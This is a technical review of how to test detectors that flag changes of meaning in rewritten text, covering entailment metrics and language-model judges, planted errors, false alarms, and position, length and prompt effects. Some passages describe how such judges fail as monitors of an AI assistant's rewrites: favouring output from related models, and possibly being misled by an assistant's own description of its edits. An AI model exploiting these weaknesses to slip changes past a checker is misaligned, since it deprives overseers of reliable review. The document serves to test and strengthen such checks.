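Consistency and AUC can disagree because, as in Frias's tests, scores can fall within every pair even when no single threshold suits every text. Suppose one summary's score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when it is altered and another's falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Consistency is 100%, but any threshold that flags both altered summaries also flags the unaltered one at 0.6. An organisation normally has only one rewrite of each document to check, so AUC is the better guide to how a detector would perform.

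SummaC was consistent on 76% of intrinsic entity errors, about 74% of circumstance errors and 61% to 67% of predicate errors. It was consistent on only 47% of coreference errors, with an AUC of 50.1%. Intrinsic errors were harder to detect than extrinsic ones for every metric, probably because the wrong words also appear in the article.

When writers could choose their own errors, the AUC of most metrics fell slightly. One writer weakened a claim in a summary about a footballer's contract by changing "has signed" to "is considering signing", and only eight of the 12 metrics gave the summary a lower score. All 12 did so when another writer changed "urged" to "discouraged" in the same summary.

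On a similar collection with machine-written errors, most metrics had an AUC of 70% to 84%. Ma and colleagues conclude that errors written by people are harder to detect. They may be right, but machine-written summaries can contain several errors each, which would also make them easier to catch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of BUMP's unaltered summaries may have been inaccurate, which would make them bad controls. BUMP also tests only the forward direction, so it doesn't measure recall for omissions.

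### More recent results

Huang and colleagues tested two newer models on 8,723 sentences from X-ray reports with planted errors and 10,790 unchanged sentences, comparing each with the complete original report. One was an openly available entailment model built on DeBERTa. The other was Jev, which returns probabilities that a report supports, contradicts or does not address a claim. On errors of fact, the AUC was 96.1% for the entailment model and 96.8% for Jev. They reported recall by type only for Jev, at a threshold of 0.5:

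| Planted error | Sentences | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Added medical device | 910 | 94.5% |
| False negation | 1,398 | 91.9% |
| Changed position of a device | 438 | 90.4% |
| Changed measurement | 67 | 89.6% |
| Changed location | 950 | 89.5% |
| Changed severity | 849 | 84.9% |
| False prediction | 2,059 | 84.4% |
| Changed name of a device | 414 | 66.9% |
| Typing error | 1,131 | 2.9% |
| Repetition | 380 | 0.3% |

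The low figures for typing errors and repetition are a good sign, since most such edits don't change the meaning. But the high AUC figures are not comparable with those from BUMP, because the unchanged sentences appear word for word in the original report, which makes them easy controls. The collection also had 346 neutral rewrites that might have served as reworded controls, but Huang and colleagues excluded them.

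Another experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to a test on paraphrases. It used 847 pairs of rewritten medical texts. Each pair had one version with synonyms and one with the opposite meaning. Jev gave the synonym version the lower error score 97.3% of the time. This shows that Jev can rank the two versions, but not how often it would raise a false alarm at any given threshold. The researchers also had to reconstruct which original each rewrite came from.

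### False alarms on paraphrases

The low contradiction rates that Mujahid and colleagues found on paraphrases are encouraging, but flagging only contradictions would miss many additions and omissions. Scores that measure support were less stable. Paraphrasing summaries of legal judgments lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.38 for AlignScore, a metric trained partly on entailment, and from 0.33 to 0.21 for a trained version of SummaC. The simple version of SummaC barely changed, going from 0.38 to 0.39. These metrics compared summaries with much longer sources, so the figures may not apply to rewrites of about the same length. Still, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that an entailment-based checker performed close to chance on summaries, where the output paraphrases its source.

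The entailment model labelled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the "logically equivalent" negated rewrites as contradictions. Mujahid and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o had added negations as instructed. But in the example they print, systems that "learn from observations" became systems that "do not learn from observations", which changes the meaning. Many of the contradiction labels may therefore be correct, and the low scores that UniEval and other metrics gave these rewrites are weak evidence of a fault in the metrics.

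Huang and colleagues found a clearer mistake with a double negation. Jev labelled "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion" as contradicted by a report that stated that the effusion was present.

Formatting can also cause false alarms. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) reports a check in which an entailment model compared a list item with text that already contained it. The entailment probability was 0.009 with the list markers in place and 0.995 without them. Controls should therefore include lists and headings if the organisation's documents do.

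### Matching sentences, pronouns and numbers

A detector that works sentence by sentence has to find the right sentences to compare. *LongRecall* (2025), which checks whether long answers contain the facts they should, traces each fact it wrongly counts as missing to one of two mistakes. Either the program never selected the matching passage, or the model rejected the passage once it was selected. Either mistake would cause a false alarm in a detector of meaning change. A tester can tell them apart by giving the model the right passage by hand. If the false alarm disappears, the mistake was in the matching.

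Merged and split sentences cause false alarms even when the model makes no mistake. Suppose a rewrite of the trial report merges two sentences into "Every morning, half of the 412 patients took a new drug." No single sentence of the original contains both the number and the treatment, so the forward test flags the merged sentence. If the rewrite instead splits the first sentence into "The trial enrolled 412 patients aged 65 or over" and "All had high blood pressure", neither part entails the original sentence, so the reverse test flags it.

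The obvious remedy is to use longer premises. When Laban and colleagues grouped article sentences in pairs, SummaC's balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 70.3% to 71.2% with one entailment model and from 72.1% to 72.5% with another. Their pairs did not overlap, so a summary sentence that merged the second and third sentences of an article would still have lacked an adequate premise. Overlapping groups would avoid this. Mujahid and colleagues matched each summary sentence with similar source sentences, then added the sentences around each match. With two neighbours on either side, AlignScore's average for legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64. They did not test altered summaries, whose scores could also rise, making real changes harder to catch.

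Pronouns can make a detector miss a change. Suppose a handbook says, "Permanent staff may resign at any time. They must give a month's notice. Temporary staff may also resign at any time. They must give a week's notice." If a tester changes "a week's" to "a month's", the altered sentence matches the one about permanent staff word for word, and the forward test passes it. The reverse test may catch the change, because "a week's notice" no longer appears anywhere. But if the tester swaps the two periods, every sentence has an exact match in both directions. Replacing each pronoun with its noun would solve this case, although a program that chooses the wrong noun will create new errors.

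Checking a number can require arithmetic as well as matching. "206 patients took the drug" is a faithful rewrite of the trial report, but to verify it the model has to take half of 412, and the report gives "half" and "412" in different sentences. There is little evidence on altered numbers. Jev caught 60 of the 67 changed measurements, which is consistent with a true recall from about 80% to 95%. *FRED* (2025) found that two small language models trained to detect errors did poorly on numerical errors in financial text, but these were not entailment models. A tester can plant "208 patients took the drug" and use "206 patients took the drug" as its control. A detector that flags both has probably not done the calculation, but measuring only recall would credit it with catching the error.

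## Testing language-model judges

A model judge answers whatever question the tester writes, whereas an entailment model only estimates whether one text supports another. The judge can therefore compare whole documents, resolve pronouns, and recognize that half of 412 is 206. But its error rates apply only to one combination of model, prompt, answer format and number of runs. If any of these changes, the tester has to treat the result as a new detector and measure it again.

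### Four forms of answer

A judge can answer in at least four forms. The table shows what each form tests and how it can fail when a tester changes "may also reduce" to "also reduces" in the trial rewrite, which removes the hedge.

| Form of answer | What the planted change tests | How the judge can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A similarity score from 0 to 100 | Whether the score falls below the threshold | The score drops from 97 to 95, but some faithful rewrites score 93 |
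| A yes-or-no verdict | Whether the judge counts the change as a change of meaning | It treats the lost hedge as minor and answers "same meaning" |
| A list of differences with quotations | Whether the lost hedge is on the list | It lists only harmless differences, or quotes words that are in neither text |
| One narrow question per sentence, with code comparing the answers | Whether the judge finds a hedge in the original sentence and none in the edited one | It overlooks the original hedge, or nobody wrote a question about hedges |

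A tester who asks the judge for a score can choose the threshold for a flag, whereas a yes-or-no verdict depends on a standard within the model that nobody can see or adjust directly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the study of planted edits in clinical notes, compared the two formats. A judge read the transcript of a consultation and the resulting note, and checked whether the note was accurate and complete. When it answered yes or no, it flagged 32% of the sound notes and 40% of those with a planted omission. When it gave a score from 0 to 10, and any score of 7 or less counted as a flag, it flagged 6% of the sound notes and 5% of those with an omission. The format greatly affected how often the judge flagged a note but hardly affected how well it told the two kinds of note apart, with an AUC of 0.54 for the verdicts and 0.57 for the scores.

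### Why a question about the whole text misses details

The trial report makes about ten claims, and removing the hedge alters one of them. If the prompt asks how similar the two texts are in meaning, 90 or 95 is a reasonable answer, because the patients, the treatment and the main finding are all the same. The judge has answered the question correctly, yet the rewrite might persuade people to take the drug to prevent strokes. (The score may also depend on the position of the change, the length of the document and the scoring bands in the prompt.)

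A yes-or-no question can have the same weakness. Kwon showed two Claude models a source and a note that an AI system had stored from it, and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader. When the models passed a bad note, their explanations included the remark that it "accurately captures the core fact". Kwon concludes that the models checked whether the note kept the main claim and overlooked the loss of its hedge or its source. This result comes from only one prompt, and another might do better.

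A tester can look for this weakness by measuring recall separately on planted changes that reverse the trial's main finding (negations and swapped entities) and on those that don't (removed hedges and attributions). If recall is much lower on the second group, the judge is probably checking little beyond the main finding.

### Checking the judge's quotations

A judge that lists differences can quote the exact words from both texts for each difference. For the removed hedge, it should return "may also lower" from the original and "also reduces" from the rewrite. A program then searches the texts for the quotations and discards any item whose words it can't find.

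A judge that reports an omission has no words in the rewrite to quote. Kwon faced the reverse problem in a component of FACTWASH that looks for claims the source never made. To report an unsupported claim, the model must quote the closest passage in the source. A judge looking for omissions could similarly quote the closest passage in the rewrite, which would at least show that it checked that passage.

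Requiring a judge to cite evidence can reduce false complaints. Kumar and colleagues had a judge check answers to questions against source passages. When they numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by only half a percentage point.

However, a judge can quote real text from the source and still reach the wrong verdict. Kwon's direct judge quoted the source on 89 of 90 items but misjudged more than a dozen of them. The component that looks for added claims also had to quote real text, but only 8 of the 14 notes it flagged contained an added claim, and it missed 19 of the 27 notes with added claims.

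Testers also need a rule for deciding whether an item on the judge's list refers to the planted change. Kumar and colleagues tried two rules on a judge that had not seen the source. Recall was 95% when they counted any overlap between the judge's quotations and the words that human annotators had marked as wrong, but 65% when a small language model decided whether the complaint identified the error. The judge had quoted so much of the text that some overlap was almost certain. For planted changes, requiring a short quotation at the recorded place and a description that matches the recorded type is safer.

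### Counting a catch only for the right reason

A judge may flag an altered copy for a reason unrelated to the planted change. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) designed the scoring in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* to exclude these accidental detections. They studied a narrower error, citing a document after a newer one has replaced it. Their test used 48 pairs of internet technical standards, whose publisher records every replacement.

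For each pair, they wrote one answer that wrongly cited the old standard. They also prepared three correct answers as controls:

- One cited the new standard.
- One cited the old standard for a date when it was still in force.
- One cited a different old standard, which a newer document had amended but not replaced.

A catch counted only if the judge named the cited document and gave the reason that another had replaced it.

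When judges had the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, the rule had little effect on catches but greatly reduced false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro made some complaint about 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new standard, but never claimed that the standard was out of date. Counting every complaint would have given it a false-alarm rate of 46% instead of zero. The rule affected catches more when the judge had less evidence. In a pilot, when Gemini saw only the citation, it complained about all 24 wrong answers but gave the right reason for just 11.

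The controls with earlier dates showed that one judge, Qwen 2.5 32B, was barely checking dates. In the pilot, it caught 42 of 48 wrong citations, about as many as the leading models, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 citations of the same documents at dates when they were in force. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to 5.

The same lucky catches can inflate recall on planted changes. Suppose a judge identifies half of them, and also makes an irrelevant complaint about 40% of all rewrites, whether or not they contain a change. If any complaint counts as a catch, its recall is:

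0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 70%

The detection rate is 50% if we count only the edits that the judge flagged for the right reason. But if an organisation sends every flagged rewrite to a person, all irrelevant complaints should count as false alarms, because they waste that person's time.

### One narrow question at a time

FACTWASH includes an optional component, which Kwon calls the witness, that uses a language model to check one sentence at a time. The model answers yes or no to whether the sentence marks its claim as uncertain and whether it attributes the claim to somebody, and it returns the words that led to each yes. If those words are not in the sentence, the program discards the reply. Ordinary code, not the model, then compares the source and the note, as it does with the word lists, so the model can't pass a sentence just because its main claim survived.

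Kwon compared the witness, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, with the word lists on sentences that other researchers had annotated. Each type of cue had 200 sentences, half of which contained it. Unusable replies counted as misses.

| Cue | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Word list | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Hedge | Witness | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Attribution | Word list | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Attribution | Witness | 0.87 | 0.60 |

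These single-sentence figures allow a rough estimate for planted changes. To catch a removed hedge, the witness has to report a hedge in the original sentence and none in the edited one. Its precision and recall imply that it reports a hedge in about 3% of sentences without one. It would therefore catch about 77% of removed hedges (0.79 × 0.97), compared with about 61% for the word list.

When a faithful rewrite replaces one hedge with another, the witness raises a false alarm in about 17% of cases, by the same calculation used for the word lists. The word list's rate on these sentences is 24%.

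Some changes will go undetected however well the model answers its questions. Changing "may reduce" to "very probably reduces" makes the claim stronger, but both versions contain a hedge. An altered number also goes undetected unless one of the questions covers numbers. Testers should therefore plant changes of degree as well as complete removals, and include types of change that none of the questions cover. In the released version of FACTWASH, the witness can only withdraw flags that the word lists raised, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch changes the lists missed.

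### What to show the judge

A judge needs the source to determine what a rewrite changed. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the source helps by giving judges the same text with and without the source, changing nothing else. On 1,100 claims with human labels, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. The most expensive judge, which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, did far worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

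The gain sometimes came from flagging fewer correct sentences rather than finding more errors. On sentences from news summaries, giving the judge the article cut the share of correct sentences it flagged from 80% to 31%, while the share of errors it found fell from 93% to 84%. Measured by recall alone, the judge would have appeared worse with the article.

Adding a good human-written summary made the judge less accurate. Given both the article and this reference summary, it flagged 70% of the correct sentences. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported, although the article supported it. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer. Rewriting is more like summarising, because a text has many faithful rewrites. A tester should therefore probably not show the judge a certified control as an example of a good answer.

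The judge may not need the whole source to check the claims in a text. In another experiment, it received only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, and kept 98% of its recall with slightly more false alarms. This shortcut is risky for detecting meaning change, because if a rewrite drops a claim, a program that selects source passages based on the rewrite may miss the sentence that contained it.

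False alarms can do further damage if the assistant revises its text in response. Kumar and colleagues had models revise responses using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The responses met 84% of their requirements before revision and 70% after it, compared with 87% when the models were simply told to revise. The judge's reports led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that they had already met.

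A judge may also rely too heavily on other information in the prompt. Shah and colleagues deleted half of the replacements from a record of replacements, then gave their judges both documents and a line from that record. When a document's entry had been deleted, the line wrongly listed the document as in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected wrong citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
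|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges made no comment on most of the citations they missed. The warning led three of the judges to recover most of the detections they had lost, but they again flagged documents that a newer document had only amended. They seem to have gone back to relying on the documents instead of weighing both kinds of evidence.

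An assistant's description of its edits, such as "I have only tidied the wording", might mislead a judge in a similar way. Shah and colleagues did not test this, but a tester could easily do so by running the judge on the same altered copies with and without the description.

### Finding what is missing

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested how well language models find missing text. They removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. The models received both versions and had to list exactly what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, and none scored above 40% on the code.

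Added text was much easier to find than omitted text. When Fu and colleagues inserted unrelated lines, three of the models had an F1 of nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. For omissions, the same three models had an F1 of 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code.

Their explanation is that these models process a text by attending to its words, and an omission leaves no words to attend to. They support this by showing that the three models' average scores rose from 67%, 36% and 40% to 83%, 52% and 62% when they put a marker reading "missing line" at each omission. But the marker also shows the models where each omission is, which weakens this evidence.

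The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which may be partly due to the scoring. A model that finds every missing line but always lists five others by mistake would have an F1 of 95% with 50 lines missing, but 67% with only five missing. A tester who plants one omission per rewrite should therefore report recall and false alarms separately.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the scores are probably out of date. The task was also unusual, because a simple program can find deleted lines when everything else is unchanged. That program doesn't work after a full rewrite, where the judge has to distinguish missing claims from reworded ones.

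*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on clinical notes, all using one GPT model with its reasoning switched off. When a planted edit added or altered something, the judges scored the edited note below the version without the error in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Two of the designs had the same weakness when run on a Gemini model, with 95% and 96% for added or altered content and 55% and 68% for omissions.

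Detection improved when the judge checked for specific facts instead of answering the open question of whether anything was missing. One method lists the facts in the transcript and then asks the judge, for each fact, whether the note contains it. It flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the sound ones. Another method put the same procedure in a single prompt and allowed the model some reasoning. It flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the sound ones. The best of the original eight designs had flagged only 8% and 6.5%, respectively. The researchers chose the rules for flagging after seeing the data, so the two newer methods may do somewhat worse on other data.

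For the trial report, the model would list the ten or so claims in response to a first request. In later requests, it would check whether the rewrite states each one, for example that half the patients took a placebo. The model will never check a claim missing from its list, so a tester should also measure how often the list includes the claim that the planted change removed.

### Repeated runs and changes of prompt

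A judge can give different answers to the same texts. The designs for clinical notes gave the same verdict across runs 93% of the time. In the pilot by Shah and colleagues, repeating 72 requests changed 30 of the replies, but only one repeat changed whether the judge caught a planted edit, so a judge's wording can vary much more than its verdicts.

An organisation can run the judge several times and combine the answers, but the rule for combining them matters. Suppose each run catches 60% of planted changes and flags 5% of controls, and the runs are independent:

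| Rule for three runs | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any run flags | 94% | 14% |
| Flag if at least two runs flag | 65% | 0.7% |

In practice, runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so both rules will usually change the rates by less than this. On the clinical notes, combining eight scores instead of using one raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 90% to 94% for added or altered content and from 59% to 63% for omissions.

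Repeated runs do not make the test set larger. Running a judge ten times on 50 altered copies still tests only 50 planted changes, and treating the 500 results as independent would make the estimate look far too precise. Shah and colleagues avoided this by analysing document pairs instead of individual replies.

A new prompt can raise recall just by making the judge flag more texts. On one set of medical texts, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* added a question to the judge's prompt about whether the text was complete. Recall rose from 88% to 97%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 53% to 73%. The AUC was about 0.80 with both prompts, so the judge was no better at telling sound texts from faulty ones.

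The order of the prompt can affect a model's score. When Fu and colleagues put the instructions after the documents instead of before them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 79% to 66%, while its scores on numbers and code barely changed.

A prompt can also reveal the test answers. Kwon wrote an early prompt for the witness while looking at its failures, and included exact phrases from the test set. The witness scored 100% with those phrases in the prompt and 93% without them. Keeping development and test items separate is meant to prevent this.

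### Judges related to the model that wrote or planted the edit

A judge may share habits of wording and judgement with other models from its family. It may therefore be too lenient towards a rewrite that one of them wrote. It may also miss a change that one of them planted, since the altered wording may resemble its own.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a test of such favouritism among models that ranked answers to medical questions. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the ranks outside judges gave it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does not prevent it.

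Judges favoured answers from their own family by about the same amount. But this calculation included each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show whether judges also favoured a sibling model's answers. Ranking medical answers is also a different task from comparing meanings. If a similar bias affects detectors, a judge related to the assistant that wrote the rewrites will flag fewer of them, whether or not the meaning changed, so its recall and false-alarm rate will both be lower than on another assistant's work.

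Earlier studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) link this favouritism to the probability the judge assigns to the text. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that related models may agree because they share training. If the planting model, a checking model and the judge are related, their agreement therefore isn't independent confirmation.

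A tester can measure the effect by having two unrelated models, A and B, plant the same types of change, and adding an outside judge, C. Suppose the results are:

| Judge | Recall on changes planted by A | Recall on changes planted by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% |
| C | 70% | 75% |

Judge A does 15 percentage points worse on its own changes. But C also does 5 points worse on them, which suggests that A's changes are harder to spot. The other 10 points might come from A judging its own changes. With only 100 changes from each model, the margin of error on that 10-point figure could be as large as 18 points, so a small test can easily miss a real bias or suggest one that isn't there. If a tester can't run a larger test, it is safer to choose a judge from a different model family than both the assistant and the model that planted the changes.

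## Measuring how a judge responds to the position and size of a change

Adding "not" to the main finding of the trial report makes the report wrong, wherever the finding appears and however long the report is. But a judge's score may depend on the position of the change and the length of the report. If it does, recall measured on short texts with a change near the top may overestimate or underestimate recall on long documents with a change near the end.

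### Three meanings of size

A change can be "small" because it does little harm, alters few words, or affects little of the document. These examples start from the four-sentence trial rewrite.

| Edit | Severity | Words altered | Share of sentences altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "had dropped more" → "had not dropped more" | High | 1 added | 1 of 4 |
| The same edit, with the rewrite inside a newsletter of 40 sentences | High | 1 added | 1 of 40 |
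| "412 participants" → "413 participants" | Low | 1 replaced | 1 of 4 |
| Added: "The investigators thanked the nurses, the patients and their families for their help." | Low | 13 added | 1 of 5 |

A program can count words and sentences, but people have to rate the severity. In a test set the three often rise together, because it is natural to plant a serious error as a whole false sentence and a minor one as a single altered word. Suppose a judge has these recall figures, which are invented:

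| | One or two words altered | A whole sentence altered |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change | 20% | 75% |
| Serious change | 30% | 90% |

Recall rises from 20% for minor one-word changes to 90% for serious whole-sentence changes. Most of that rise comes from the number of words changed, and severity adds only 10 to 15 percentage points. A tester who planted only these two kinds of change might mistake the effect of length for an effect of severity.

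### Crossing the factors

The simplest way to study position is to vary it alone, for example by moving a negation from the first sentence of a ten-sentence text to the last. The tester can then return to the starting point and vary the text's length, then the type of change. But each result holds only for that starting point. This procedure will not reveal whether position matters for negations but not for altered names, or only when the surrounding text is on the same subject.

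In a crossed design, the tester tries every combination of the factors. Three types of change, three positions, two lengths and two kinds of surrounding text (related to the altered sentence or not) make 36 combinations. At 25 altered copies per combination, the tester needs 900 copies. Recall for a single combination has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points if the true figure is 50%. But each copy counts towards every factor, so recall for each position is based on 300 copies and has a margin of about 6 points, if the copies are independent. The tester also needs controls for each length and each kind of surrounding text, since the false-alarm rate may vary with those too.

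Aksoy and colleagues ran a much larger crossed design on seven judges: GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4. A program altered one sentence from a Wikipedia article by inserting "not", by swapping "and" and "or", or by replacing a person, place, language or date with another from the same article. It put zero to nine sentences before the altered sentence and zero to nine after it, giving 100 positions in texts of 1 to 19 sentences. The surrounding sentences came either from the same article or from a randomly chosen one. Three types of change, two kinds of surroundings, 100 positions and seven judges make 4,200 settings. In each setting, the judge compared at least 100 altered texts with their unaltered versions and scored how similar they were in meaning from 0 to 100.

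The researchers used only articles that allowed all three types of change, so no type had easier texts than another. They always took the altered sentence from around the middle of its article and fitted the surrounding text to it, so a change in first place was not a change to the article's opening sentence, which often defines the subject. This isolates the effect of position, but it does not show how judges treat changes to real opening sentences.

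### Where the change stands

To measure the effect of position, Aksoy and colleagues subtracted the average score for changes in the first half of the text from the average for changes in the second half. A positive difference means that early changes lowered the score more. With the original surrounding text, the difference reached 6.0 points for Gemma 4 and 5.3 for GPT-4o, both for negations. For the other five judges, it was about one point at most.

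A statistical test found that position affected the scores in 31 of the 42 combinations of judge, type and surroundings. But each half contributed at least 4,500 scores per combination, enough to detect differences too small to matter.

Averaging over halves can also hide larger differences. When the researchers compared individual positions, GPT-4o's scores for a negation in the first sentence and in the last differed by up to 16.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores differed by less than 3 points for every pair of mirrored positions.

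GPT-4o's results also show why the factors need to be tested in combination. When the surrounding text was unrelated, its bias against early negations shrank, and its bias for the other two types of change reversed, so later changes lowered the score more. A tester who tried only one combination could have reported a bias in either direction.

Position seems to matter differently in a financial benchmark. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 973 mostly Chinese documents and reported results for errors at the beginning, middle and end. Seven of the nine models and variants did best at the end, and seven did worst, or tied for worst, in the middle. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 22.7 at the beginning, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 at the end.

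However, these models had to notice an impossible date or two figures that disagreed by reading a single text without the original, which is a different task from comparing two versions. The errors also differed between positions, so those in the middle may have been harder to find. He and colleagues do not specify what the position figures measure, either. All three of Qwen3-14B's figures are below 23, although it found 37.5% of the errors in the main test. The benchmark is still a reason to treat the middle as a separate position, because comparing the two halves of a document would average out any weakness there.

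### Length and surrounding text

The longer the text, the smaller the share that one altered sentence makes up. If a judge scored each text by the share of sentences that stayed the same, a text of *k* sentences with one altered would score:

100 × (*k* − 1) ÷ *k*

A formula that deducts only the altered sentence's share of the text gives a score of 50 for two sentences, 90 for ten and about 95 for 19. All seven judges gave higher average scores to longer texts. With the original surroundings, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged above this formula at every length, while GPT-4o averaged below it at nearly every length.

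When a detector uses a fixed threshold, its recall can therefore depend on the length of the text. If scores below 90 count as flags, a judge that followed the formula exactly would catch every change in texts of up to nine sentences and none in longer ones. Testers should report recall by length and, as with entailment models, may need a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

Comparing short documents with long ones can mix the effect of length with the effects of other differences between them. The best F1 that He and colleagues obtained was 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents in the benchmark. But they also chose the types of error to suit each kind of document, so length may explain only part of the gap.

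The surrounding text also affected the scores. Unrelated text raised the average score in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and type, by up to 9.7 points (for negations scored by Gemma 4). Aksoy and colleagues had considered that related text might help a judge to dismiss the altered sentence as a slip, which would raise the score, or might contradict the sentence and make the change look worse. In their example, a negated claim that O'Hare airport is busier than Midway conflicts with sentences describing O'Hare as an airline hub, but it hardly matters in an article about the film *Goodfellas*.

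The results fit the second account better. Negations are probably the changes most likely to contradict their surroundings, and their scores rose most. For Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the rise was also concentrated among the lowest scores. The 10th-percentile score rose by 30 points for Gemma and 15 for Claude, while scores in the upper 40% rose by 5 points or less.

These results suggest that recall would look too low if testers made long texts by padding short ones with paragraphs on other subjects.

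### Type of change and wording of the prompt

In both kinds of surroundings, all seven judges penalised negations most, replaced names and dates less, and exchanges of "and" and "or" least, but the size of the gaps varied greatly between judges. With the original surroundings, GPT-4o scored negations 37 points lower than "and/or" exchanges, Gemma 4 scored them 15 points lower, and the GPT-5.6 models scored them only 5 or 6 points lower. Even when the whole text was one negated sentence, average scores ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

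This agreement does not show that the judges ranked the changes by harm. The program negated every sentence by inserting "not", so a judge could get the same result by treating any new "not" as serious. As for "and" and "or", Aksoy and colleagues mention *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*, a dispute in which a missing comma made the scope of a conjunction ambiguous and led to a settlement of several million dollars. An organisation that rewrites contracts should probably plant many changes to "and" and "or" and report recall for them separately.

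The scores also depended on the prompt. All the results so far come from the prompt with four bands of scores, and many of GPT-4o's scores fell at the edges of those bands. When it scored negations in their original surroundings, 78% of its scores were 25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76.

For Gemma 4, removing the bands from the prompt raised the average score for negations from 81 to 91 and cut their position bias from 6.0 points to 0.9, so the bias came mostly from using the model with that prompt. The bands may exaggerate slight differences, since a judge that chooses a different band may move the score by 25 points.

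With the six-level scale, the average score for negations fell to 64, and nearly half of the negated texts scored exactly 66, the top of the level for texts in which "some important information differs or is missing". A detector would catch all of these if it flagged scores of 66 or less, but none if it flagged only scores below 66. With the same prompt, 75% of the "and/or" exchanges scored in the top level, which is reserved for completely equivalent texts.

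Negations still scored lowest under both of these prompts, and longer texts and unrelated surroundings still raised the scores, though the sizes of these effects changed. The prompt that extracted facts as triples cannot be used in this comparison because it had already failed the identical-document test. No other judge received the alternative prompts, so the effects may differ for other judges.

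### Why a score is not a detection

When one sentence was negated in a text of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. If a score below 90 counts as flagging the change, recall is 1% for Sol and 84% for GPT-4o.

These results don't show that GPT-4o is the better detector, because Aksoy and colleagues compared each altered text with an otherwise identical copy and so didn't test faithful rewrites in new words. Suppose Sol gives faithful rewrites 98 or more and negated ones between 92 and 96, while GPT-4o gives both kinds about 75. A threshold of 97 would then separate Sol's scores without error. No threshold would separate GPT-4o's, and a recall of 84% would come with a false-alarm rate of about 84%. Both sets of scores for faithful rewrites are hypothetical, but the experiment doesn't rule them out. A tester could settle the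 matter by running the same crossed design on matched pairs made from faithful rewrites.

Judges differ in harshness on other tasks too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the marks that models and people gave to school essays. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below. On another collection, two trained human raters differed in average harshness by no more than 1% of the scale, while the models were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Correlations with the human marks do not reveal these differences, because adding 100 points to every mark a model gives leaves its correlation unchanged. A threshold chosen for one judge therefore can't be used for another, even if both correlate equally well with human ratings.

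### Adding more errors to the same text

Another way to vary size is to keep adding errors to one text. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) did this with answers to 100 questions in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*. A language model paraphrased each correct answer, then altered more of its facts at each of four further levels, until only about 20% were still correct. The judges did receive the correct answer for comparison, so the task is closer to detecting meaning change than the financial benchmark is.

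Six judges marked each answer from 1 to 5. The correlation between mark and error level ranged from −0.62 to −0.74. A correlation of −1 would mean that marks fell in a straight line as errors accumulated. RAGAS, a method that splits both answers into claims and compares them, reached −0.87, and a version using an entailment model reached −0.82 or −0.83. Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that the claim-based methods are better at detecting factual errors.

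Their results show that these methods are better at following the amount of error, which is not the same thing. Consider two invented judges:

| Judge | Paraphrase | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.71 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −0.97 |

Judge A separates every altered answer from the paraphrase, but its correlation is much weaker than Judge B's. Judge B misses every answer at level 1, where the errors are fewest. Most faulty rewrites probably contain only one or two changes of meaning, so telling level 1 apart from the paraphrase matters most. A method that counts claims also has an advantage in a test where each level alters more claims than the one before.

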